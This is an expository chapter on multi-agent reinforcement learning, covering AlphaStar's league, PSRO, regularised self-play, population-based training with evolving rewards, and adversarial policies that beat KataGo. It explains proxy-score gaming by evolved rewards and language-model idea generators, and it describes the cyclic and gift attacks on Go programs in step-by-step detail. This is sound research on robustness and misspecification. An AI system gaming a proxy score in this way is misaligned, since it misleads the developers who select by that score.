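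Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The league's overall score rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The researchers calculated this score by letting two populations each choose the best mixture of their own players, then computing the expected result between the mixtures. A population with a high score can exploit its rival without being very exploitable itself.

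The Elo gains should be interpreted with some caution. The test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from a full league run, so agents that had trained with league exploiters may have been better prepared for the test. Training exploiters also takes extra computing power, and the comparison does not show how well main agents alone could have done with the same total.

Human data made the largest difference. An agent that started from random weights reached an Elo of only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot. The imitation network scored 936 before any reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning from there added only 84 points. A KL penalty for moving away from the imitation network brought the score to 1400. Rewards for following build orders and other strategy statistics from human games brought it to 1540.

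One reason is exploration. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, and random variation is very unlikely to find the thousands of actions needed to build and use them well. The other is memory, since the penalty and the extra rewards keep the agent using human strategies after it finds one that wins more often. The frozen imitation network is an anchor, like the reference model in language-model training. A league stores only strategies that its agents have already played, so the initial variety has to come from elsewhere.

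### Evidence against cycling

To check for cycles in the full run, Vinyals and colleagues calculated a Nash equilibrium over all stored players at each point in training. Most of the weight was on recent players, whereas cycling would have kept old players in the equilibrium or brought them back. Player 40, for instance, entered the equilibrium when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it completely.

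The table of results between players also supports this. The researchers counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone. They included only cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out opponents trained to follow particular human strategies. The league was therefore highly non-transitive, but its main agents still improved almost steadily.

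All of these tests depend on the opponents available. A strategy that no agent in the league had discovered would get no weight in the equilibrium and appear in no cycle. AlphaStar faced a wider test against people on the public server, where it reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. But it played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions do not directly measure how far someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

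### Policy Space Response Oracles

AlphaStar's league resembles *Policy Space Response Oracles* (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017. PSRO builds its population in a loop:

1. Play all stored policies against one another and record the average results.
2. Treat the choice of a stored policy as a game of its own, and compute a Nash equilibrium of that game.
3. Train a new policy to beat the equilibrium mixture, and add it to the population.

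In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. Once it has all three, the equilibrium mixture is one third of each, and its exploitability is zero. The average strategy in fictitious play only approaches this mixture.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains that PSRO's loop comes from double oracle, an older method that is certain to reach equilibrium if every new policy is an exact best response. PSRO approximates the best response with reinforcement learning, so it has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem in every round, and it may need many rounds.

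A league saves some of this work. AlphaStar's main agents never restart from scratch, and the league chooses their opponents by win rate instead of calculating an equilibrium. The league also has exploiters that search for particular kinds of weakness, while PSRO has no separate agents for this. However, the league does not have double oracle's guarantee. PSRO's final output is a mixture of policies, from which a player draws one at the start of each game, while each AlphaStar main agent is a single network that has to contain all its strategies.

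### The recipe on a smaller budget

In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with one race, one map and far less computing power. They estimated that AlphaStar's whole league processed training data about 50 times faster than theirs. They first trained one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, nearly all the agents were building almost only the same five unit types.

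The exploiters were a large part of the problem. AlphaStar's main exploiters could start from the imitation network and catch up with the main agents in about a day, but the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days on Tencent's hardware. When Han and colleagues shortened the training periods, the exploiters stayed too weak to challenge the main agent because it kept improving while they started over.

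They dropped the league exploiters and introduced three new types:

- *Specific exploiters* start from one of six networks that imitate human games with a particular unit or strategy.
- *Evolutionary exploiters* restart from the past exploiter that did best against the main agent, so an attack can develop over several periods.
- *Adaptive evolutionary exploiters* continue from an earlier attack that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. Such an attack is weak enough to need work and strong enough to be worth it.

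The new league used a much wider range of units. After 25 and 33 days of training, the main agent won nine of ten games against two players at Master level, one of the highest ranks in the game. The researchers had also added hand-written rules for a few important decisions, so these results are not due to the exploiters alone.

Stronger exploiters could skew the main agent's training. For a while, the main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, before seeing any aircraft. A strong exploiter in the league at the time built a wall and then launched a fast air attack, and the main agent had learned to expect the same from any opponent that built a wall. Several strong exploiters with similar strategies could also distort the mix of opponents and cause sudden changes in the main agent's predictions of who would win.

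During reinforcement learning, the main agent's opening builds also moved steadily away from human ones, even though it was rewarded for following them in a quarter of its games and penalised for departing from the imitation network in the first four minutes. When the researchers applied the human-strategy rewards in every game, the openings stayed close to human ones but the agent improved much more slowly. They kept the rewards at a quarter of games. This movement is not objective drift, because the human openings were meant to help the agent win, but it shows that incentives to stay close to human behaviour can fail when they compete with the main reward.

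### Exploiters with a goal

A main exploiter that stops winning may mean that the main agents have no weaknesses left, or that the exploiter is no longer good enough to find them. AlphaStar's main exploiters did get weaker over time, and Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues concluded instead that the exploiters in their own replica of AlphaStar had gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses. They also found recorded games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, such as the "cannon rush", where a player builds defensive cannons next to the opponent's base early in the game. DeepMind's held-out opponents had included an agent that followed a cannon rush, but testing against that version did not show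 how AlphaStar would do against others.

Huang and colleagues had most exploiters each follow a specific human strategy until their next reset. One group started from the main agent's latest weights and used strategies that already worked well for that agent, looking for flaws in how it carried them out. Another group started from the imitation network and used strategies that the main agent could not yet execute properly. These exploiters earned a reward for each correct step in the build order up to the first mistake. The researchers also trained all the agents to infer the opponent's hidden strategy and rewarded them for scouting.

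After ten days, the resulting main agent, ROA-Star, and the AlphaStar replica each played every model in the two leagues. ROA-Star won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. The replica won 70% on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. Shorter tests suggested that both the new exploiters and the opponent modelling had helped. The replica trained on much less hardware than DeepMind had used, so the 1% figure may not apply to the original AlphaStar.

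Huang and colleagues then ran a kind of test that AlphaStar had not faced, in which three professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star after 50 days of training and were encouraged to try different methods and look for weaknesses. The program led all three in the early games, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, so a shorter match would have overstated its strength. It finished 12–8 against one player and 10–10 against the other two. No player found a strategy that beat it every time.

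### Self-play without a league

Researchers have also tried to prevent cycles by changing the learning rule. The most common approach is *regularisation*, which penalises a policy for becoming too predictable or moving too far at once. Rudolph and colleagues give a clear example, a method called magnetic mirror descent:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$$

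The first term favours actions with a high value $q(a)$ against the current opponent. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" $\rho$, often random play, with strength $\alpha$. The third limits the size of each step, and a smaller $\eta$ means smaller steps. In the disc game, the policy spirals inwards if the pull towards the centre is strong enough to overcome self-play's outward movement.

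The pull also introduces an error when the equilibrium is not at the magnet. For example, if a win with rock counts double in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium plays paper half the time. With a magnet that plays each move one third of the time and $\alpha = 1$, the regularised solution plays paper 39% of the time and has an exploitability of 0.13. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 reduces the exploitability to about 0.03. Developers therefore usually start with a strong pull and weaken it during training.

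*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that self-play with one policy gradient method, which directly adjusts action probabilities to raise expected reward, approaches such a regularised equilibrium. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the run, which may not be the last.

Rudolph and colleagues compared the approaches by measuring exploitability directly. They wrote software that finds the exact best response in five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The largest game has about 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to act. They tried 50 settings for each of seven algorithms in each game, then repeated the best five settings with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000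 runs.

Three general-purpose policy gradient methods with regularisation had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal to one another. PSRO did poorly in three of the games but sometimes found an equilibrium in Dark Hex. The first player in Dark Hex can guarantee a win without randomising, which may suit a method built from separate best responses. A neural version of fictitious play and an earlier form of regularised self-play sometimes matched the three policy gradient methods but were usually worse.

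A policy can be less exploitable than one trained with PSRO and still be substantially exploitable. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of Dark Hex. If there were no draws, a perfect opponent would win about 57% and 60% of games against these policies. A solver that stores a separate strategy for every situation reduced exploitability to about 0.0004 and 0.001, but this is not practical for games the size of StarCraft.

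The researchers suspect that earlier studies made self-play look worse than it is by using too little regularisation. They also caution that four of their five games are similar, that each run lasted only 10 million steps, and that they tested only the original PSRO, not its many later variants. They did not test an AlphaStar-style league.

Stratego is a much larger game, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts through regularised self-play. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further with Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They coordinated the strength of the regularisation with the size of the updates and reduced both during training.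 When they weakened the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The match is a much better test of resistance to exploitation than AlphaStar's anonymous games, although one expert in 20 games may miss weaknesses that a trained exploiter would find. Stratego is too large for an exact calculation of exploitability.

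Ataraxos also searches before each move, using its own network to play both sides of imagined games. A KL penalty keeps the searched move close to the network's usual choices. Without this penalty, the program's Elo fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it achieved with no search. The search had started to exploit quirks of the network that other opponents did not share. Plain self-play carries the same danger, since a policy can become very good at beating its own copy.

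In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (June 2026) asked whether large real-time games need a league. Generals.io is a simpler strategy game in which players expand across a grid with a limited view and try to capture the enemy's base. The agent started from random weights and trained only against its current self. Its reward came only from winning or losing and from a bonus for keeping its choices varied. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it was strong enough to top the public rankings in ten consecutive weeks. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever.

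For play against people, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the agent's network weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations. After the early stages of training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points. They suggest that it retains responses to opponents that the current network no longer meets. That would make it similar to fictitious play but less computationally demanding. However, averaging weights does not give the same policy as averaging behaviour, and they did not measure exploitability or forgetting directly.

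A league is therefore unnecessary for superhuman play in at least some large games with hidden information. StarCraft may be different, because AlphaStar's self-play agents already had a bonus for varied choices and a penalty for diverging from the imitation network, and self-play alone still led to forgetting. Better tuning might have prevented this, or StarCraft may have too many strategies for one policy to retain unless it keeps playing old opponents. Finding out would require training both a league and well-tuned regularised self-play on StarCraft with the same computing budget, then training new exploiters against each.

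## Population-based training and rewards that evolve

AlphaStar's agents played different opponents, but all of them earned +1 for a win. Population-based training also lets training settings, including the reward, change from one generation to the next.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method as a way to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings that control how a network learns. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is one of them. In their reinforcement learning experiments, one version of the loop ran like this:

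1. Start 10 to 80 agents, each with its own weights and randomly drawn hyperparameters.
2. Train them in parallel for one to ten million steps.
3. Score each agent by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
4. If an agent is in the bottom 20%, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random agent from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and return to step 2.

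A copy inherits its parent's weights and hyperparameters. Mutation changes only the hyperparameters, while ordinary training changes the weights. Selection is based on the score in step 3, which can differ from the quantity that training maximises.

A toy problem in the paper shows why that difference is useful. The aim is to maximise $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, which peaks at 1.2 when both numbers are zero. Two learners start at 0.9 on both numbers, and each follows a flawed training signal that contains only one of the two terms. On its own, each learner drives one number to zero and stalls at a true score of about 0.4. In the population-based version, the learner with the lower true score copies the other every four steps and slightly changes its direction. This selection by true score makes up for the flawed signals, and the pair reach the true maximum.

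On a set of 3D tasks, agents averaged 106% of the human level with population-based training and 93% with a random search that used the same number of agents. Copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters helped less than copying both. Agents that trained throughout with the population's final hyperparameters did worse than agents whose hyperparameters changed during training.

### Capture the Flag

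*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to rewards. The agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The maps were randomly generated, and the agents saw only the pixels on their own screens.

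A five-minute game involves 4,500 actions per player, so a single result says little about which of them helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal reward for each of 13 game events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. This creates two nested problems:

$$\text{inner: } \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{outer: } \max_{w,\,h}\ \Pr(\text{team wins})$$

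Here $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$, $w(\rho_t)$ is the agent's internal reward for it, and $h$ stands for the hyperparameters. Reinforcement learning handles the inner problem and population-based training the outer one.

The population had 30 agents, and each trained for about 450,000 games with teammates and opponents of similar skill. From time to time, the system compared an agent with another drawn at random, using their Elo ratings to estimate which would win. If the gap passed a threshold, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, internal rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again, so it had time to learn from its new rewards.

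The agents' internal rewards changed substantially during training. The reward for picking up the enemy flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate, but later they mostly stopped. Towards the end they defended their home base more, which is consistent with the larger penalty for conceding.

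The training signal therefore changed between generations while the outer objective, winning, stayed fixed. The agents kept getting better at winning, so this was not objective drift. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag* that the agents passed average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000. In a tournament with 40 people, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Faster reactions explain only part of this advantage, because strong players still won just 21% of games against agents trained with a 267-millisecond delay.

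Agents that trained by self-play with a reward only for the final result learned nothing, and self-play agents with Quake's standard points levelled off below strong humans. Those agents also lacked a population, so their results don't show whether the evolved rewards caused the improvement. A cleaner comparison keeps the population and the network the same and changes only the reward. The researchers made this comparison on a version of the game without opponents, where a pair of agents collects as many flags as it can. Agents with Quake's points scored 14 flags per game, and agents with evolved rewards scored 23. An improved memory design raised this to 37.

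Even this comparison mixes two changes. Quake's scoring gives zero points for seven of the 13 events, including being tagged and conceding a capture, whereas the evolving rewards started with a nonzero value for all 13. Some of the gain may have come from rewarding more events rather than from evolving the rewards. Training a population with its 13 starting rewards held fixed would separate the two effects.

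### OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, as a single lineage with no competing population. People made the changes that mutation and selection had made in Capture the Flag. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run that lasted ten months. The current policy played itself in 80% of its training games and past versions in the other 20%, to guard against forgetting. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although the human side abandoned the game in 3,140 of these wins.

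The team wrote the reward by hand at the start of the project and adjusted it only slightly afterwards. Winning earned 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, and a hero's death subtracted 1. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of play, so destroying a barracks after 40 minutes earned about 0.8. In a small trial, an agent rewarded only for winning still comfortably beat a scripted program, but it learned much more slowly.

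One part of the reward did move on a schedule. A setting called *team spirit*, $\tau$, determined how much the five heroes shared:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

$\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the team average. The designers wanted $\tau = 1$, where only the team's total matters, but started at 0.3 because shared rewards make it harder to tell which hero's actions led to the reward. The training signal therefore differed from the objective at first, and the designers deliberately moved it closer.

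A team member found the remaining gap between the hand-shaped reward and winning by accident. While debugging, they replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered policy won about 55% of its games against the original. Its hand-shaped reward was about the same as before, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the improvement. Selecting policies by their wins could have favored the change.

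### Surgery and a fresh start

During those ten months the game's publisher released new versions of Dota 2, and the team kept adding inputs, actions and layers. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so they performed more than twenty "surgeries", which carried the old policy into a new network. The strictest kind required the new network to choose every action with exactly the same probability as the old one. To widen a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so the units had no effect until training changed those zeros. The largest change doubled the size of the network's memory layer and took the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. The zero-weight method did not suit this change because the units in that layer feed back into one another, so the team gave the new weights random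 values small enough not to weaken the policy noticeably.

Changes to the game itself could not be neutral, so the team often phased them in, slowly raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%. The stored past opponents needed the same surgery as the current policy. Any copy damaged in the process would have stayed weak permanently, making the pool of opponents easier to beat.

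After the match against OG, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights on the final version of the game and network. Training took two months and about 20% of the computing power used in the first run. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped. It started without the bad habits that exact copying during surgery preserves along with a policy's skills. It also benefited from what the team had learned in the first run, including a cleaner schedule of hyperparameters. Even so, Berner and colleagues conclude that the policy with the long history of surgery had levelled off at a lower skill than a fresh start could reach.

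The order of changes also mattered. One powerful item, which a hero drops on death for anyone to pick up, caused a decline in Rerun's agents that had not occurred in the first run. The team suspects the first run avoided it because the original policy received the item only after team spirit had reached 1. Two lineages can therefore end up with the same rules and nearly the same reward but behave differently.

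### Is an evolving reward safe if selection is exact?

Capture the Flag seems to support the simple rule that the inner reward may evolve freely as long as selection uses the real objective. The rule has some merit, because an agent whose internal rewards make it play worse will tend to lose and then copy a better agent.

But selection acts only on differences in win rate. If agents with two different sets of internal rewards win equally often, selection does not favour the set closer to what the designers intended. A poor reward can also spread because its agent has good weights, since the weights and rewards are copied together.

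Selection also tests agents only in the situations they play in. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in the agents. On random maps, the testers won only 25% of games even after twelve hours of practice. On one fixed map, they won consistently after six hours, having mapped the agents' favourite routes and learned to avoid them. No opponent in the population had studied the agents this way, so selection had never penalised predictable routes. The same could apply to goals. An agent with a large internal reward for tagging may keep tagging in a new setting where it no longer helps the team.

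Population-based training also favours whatever is ahead now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this greedy selection can leave performance later in training below that of a good hand-tuned schedule. A reward that teaches a valuable but slow-to-learn skill could disappear from the population before the skill improves performance.

Evolution also had much less control over the Capture the Flag rewards than it might seem. The designers chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. Mutations of 20% can make a reward larger or smaller but never change its sign, so no agent could evolve a reward for letting the other team score. The experiment is good evidence for letting evolution rebalance a sensible list of rewards, but much weaker evidence for letting it choose which events to reward or penalize.

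### When the selecting score is a proxy

Winning a game is unusually easy to measure. Suppose developers instead select Capture the Flag agents by points, with 6 points for a capture and 1 for a tag. An agent that spends a share $x$ of its time tagging and the rest carrying flags makes $80x$ tags and $10(1-x)$ captures. Its tagging also slows the opponents, who make $10(1-x)^2$ captures.

| Time spent tagging | Own captures | Opponents' captures | Lead | Points |
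|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 65 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 70 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Up to 50%, points and lead rise together, so selecting by points improves the team. Above 50%, every gain in points reduces the lead, and the highest points total in the table comes from a game that ends 0–0.

The internal rewards evolve toward whatever raises the score used for selection. Suppose an agent divides its time between two activities in proportion to its internal rewards for them. If it starts by spending 25% of its time on tagging, six mutations that each raise the reward for tagging by 20% bring that share to 50%, and six more bring it to 75%. The first six mutations help the team and the next six undo the benefit, but points rise by the same amount over each set. The reversal is visible only in a measure that plays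 no part in selection, in this case the lead in captures.

When Jaderberg and colleagues trained image generators in 2017, they selected by a quality score computed with one image classifier and reported the same kind of score computed with another, because they expected direct selection on the reported score to overfit it. The score used for selection rose from 6.39 to 6.80 and the reported score from 6.45 to 6.89, so the gain carried over. However, both scores use the same basic formula, and a flaw in it could have raised both.

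### Evolving recipes and rewards for language models

Researchers have recently applied population-based training to language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several models learn in parallel from rewards that a program can verify. The system periodically tests them on a validation set, duplicates the best and perturbs their hyperparameters, and stops training the worst. On reasoning puzzles and tool-use tasks, this produced stronger models than independent runs with the same total computing power, and it recovered from badly chosen starting hyperparameters. The hyperparameters evolve while the reward stays tied to a verifier. Because the system selects models by their scores on the validation set, which is only a sample of the tasks that matter, many rounds of selection could favour models that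 happen to suit that sample.

Language models can also propose the mutations. *LLMZero* (2026) uses language-model agents to search for training strategies that change during a run, and suggests combining this with population-based training as the next step. Other systems have a language model write the reward. *R^2E* (2026) traces this line of work to Eureka, a 2023 system that generated a reward function, trained an agent on it, reflected on the results and tried again without human help. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the search for reward functions to language-model reasoning.

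*EvoNav* (2026), which trains robots to navigate, searches a much wider range of rewards than Capture the Flag did. Each reward is written in Python. A language model receives a parent reward and a profile of how well it worked, and can then adjust the weights, add new components or change the form of the function. Nothing guarantees that a penalty stays a penalty after these changes. The designers can express their intentions only through the starting template, the task description and the metrics used for selection, so errors in those metrics matter more.

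A search of this kind can also raise its average score without finding anything better. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) trained a language model to propose ideas for training other models. In one setting, the reward for each idea was the validation accuracy it achieved when a program carried it out, or zero if the code failed. The average reward rose during training, but the best reward did not. A model can raise its average by proposing ideas that are more likely to run, even if the developers wanted better ones.

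## Weaknesses that survive every generation of Go programs

The rules of Go determine who has won, so designers don't have to invent or evolve a reward. Programs that learn from that result have far surpassed the best human players. Yet in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in more than 97% of games. Long self-play training had not removed the weakness this opponent exploits, and later attempts to train it away have only partly succeeded.

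### How KataGo learns

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. It learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, with a network that guides its search. The trained program's strength depends on how many positions it searches before each move, known as *visits*. With no search, the 2022 network plays like a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so much of the skill is judging early which groups are safe.

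The *cyclic attack* makes KataGo misjudge this:

1. The attacker builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one at a time and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could save its ring of stones by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would, but it tends to play elsewhere. Its network predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and this confidence often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

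### Training against a frozen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the attack by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo without imitating it. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see the weights.

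The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every early game against the finished KataGo, so it trained first against an early checkpoint, then later ones, and finally the latest network using more and more search. AlphaStar's main exploiters served a similar purpose, but its main agents kept learning from the attacks.

The first adversary used a simpler trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The second run produced the cyclic attack, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

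More search helps KataGo against the cyclic adversary, but it is not a practical defence. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

KataGo beats the best humans, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not fit the spinning-top hypothesis, which suggests that results involving very strong Go players should be mostly transitive. Nash clustering would put KataGo, the amateur and the adversary in the same cluster, although KataGo is far better than the other two at ordinary Go.

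Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from game records. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

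The adversary also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, though not against a much earlier one. The rest of the training made KataGo stronger at ordinary Go but did not fix the flaw.

### Adding the attack to the training games

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions. By May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94% of games without search and in all 50 test games with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

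Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this contest through two more versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. Against KataGo's own defence, further training brought the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. The win rate also depended on how much KataGo searched:

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to KataGo's |
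|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The 10% in the first row is a later estimate of the same cost that Wang and colleagues had put at 14%.

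In February 2024 Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December network to KataGo's training data. By May the new cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. The "big" adversary got around this defence mainly by getting KataGo to build a larger ring. It also beat older networks, including the one from December, so the added training had not created this weakness.

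In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to recapture one. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and this rule blocks the recapture, so a group that KataGo had as good as captured survives. The network's input includes information about which moves this rule forbids, and the sacrifice would gain nothing even without the rule. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches beyond about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could reproduce it only when KataGo used a single visit, but beat the same network at 4,096 visits with the big cyclic attack.

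### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence turned this contest into a training loop. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary, then repeated two steps for nine rounds:

1. Train the victim, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Train the adversary against a frozen copy of the new victim.

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It generally beat all the earlier adversaries too. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped prevent forgetting.

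The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, still won 59% of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much computing power as training the victim. Both totals include the original adversary and the first eight rounds of attack, because these contributed to the training of both programs.

The researchers also trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint of the original, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. This adversary had no access to the victims from the first eight rounds. It found its own version of the attack and won 81% of games against the ninth victim at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much computing power. A second adversary, which started from the finished cyclic attack, won 91% at the same setting.

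The attacks varied in the size and position of the ring and especially in the shape of the group inside it. An amateur who could stop one could almost certainly stop the others, but training on one variant did not protect the victim from the next. The defence also made the victim somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, it lost about two-thirds of its games to the 2022 network it had started from.

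### Changing the network

KataGo, Leela Zero and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points one layer at a time. Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to recognise. To test the idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from self-play and won two of three games against professionals. The researchers estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits.

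The original adversary had never played the transformer before, but won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its training took more than four times as much compute in total as the transformer's, although the additional training alone took less than the transformer's. Pelrine also beat the transformer, and found this attack the easiest of all to carry out.

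Tseng and colleagues also tested checkpoints from the training runs of the transformer and of a small convolutional network trained for comparison. In both runs, vulnerability to the cyclic attack appeared early, increased as the network got stronger at ordinary Go, and showed no sign of decreasing. The transformer became vulnerable at a higher level of skill, so its design may help slightly.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. Convolutions are therefore not the root cause of the vulnerability, though a much deeper transformer or another design might still fix it.

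### Beating ancestors and resisting outsiders

Let $v_n$ be the victim after round $n$, $a_k$ the adversary from round $k$, and $\phi(a,v)$ the probability that $a$ beats $v$, minus one half. The training loop can measure only the left side of this inequality:

$$\max_{k<n}\ \phi(a_k, v_n)\ \le\ \max_{w}\ \phi(w, v_n)$$

The right side is the victim's exploitability. For the ninth victim, the left side is close to −0.5 at about 300 visits, since the victim won nearly all of those games. The right side is at least 0.41 at 512 visits, because one of the new adversaries won 91% of its games. No table of results against earlier adversaries would show this gap.

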